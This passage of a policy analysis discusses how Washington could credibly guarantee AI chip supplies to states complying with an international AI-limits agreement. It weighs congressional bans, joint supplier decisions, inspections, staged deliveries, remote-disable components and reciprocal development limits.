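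Congress is currently more interested in requiring the president to withhold chips than in guaranteeing them to states that comply. In July Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott's approval on 3 December cleared the way for the final defence package to include it (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). China cannot buy those chips now, so the ban would mostly take away the president's power to offer them. That would weaken the American position in any negotiation over AI limits during those months.

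Washington could also agree to cut off a member only after a joint decision with other suppliers. But as long as the foreign direct product rule covers those suppliers' chips, BIS could still block sales the group had approved. Requiring a joint decision would therefore protect a compliant state only if Washington also gave up its separate power to block sales to members. It could take that power back by issuing a new regulation, but its allies could then object to a clear breach and would have some reason to stop helping with enforcement.

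Independent inspectors could establish whether a state had complied, and the agreement could require chip sales to resume within, say, 30 days of a favourable report. This would make an American refusal obvious but would not prevent it. Washington left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran despite favourable inspection reports. An administration could also accept the inspectors' findings and refuse chips for another reason, such as a buyer's links to the Chinese military.

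A more practical protection would be to deliver chips early, in stages that match the state's own concessions. China might receive one shipment when inspectors arrived and another after their first report. Washington could cancel later shipments, but the delivered chips would keep working, and China could keep them even if it cheated. Belfield's idea of a component that stops a chip unless an outside party renews its approval would solve that problem. But if American officials controlled the approvals, Washington could also disable the chips of a state that had complied.

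Equal limits on American developers would give Washington a reason not to cut off China while China was complying, because China could respond by resuming its own training runs. This protection depends on China's ability to catch up. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so it could drop its own limits and pull ahead while China was still looking for hardware. Malaysia has no frontier training runs to resume, so it would have to rely on American law, other suppliers and the chips it had already received.
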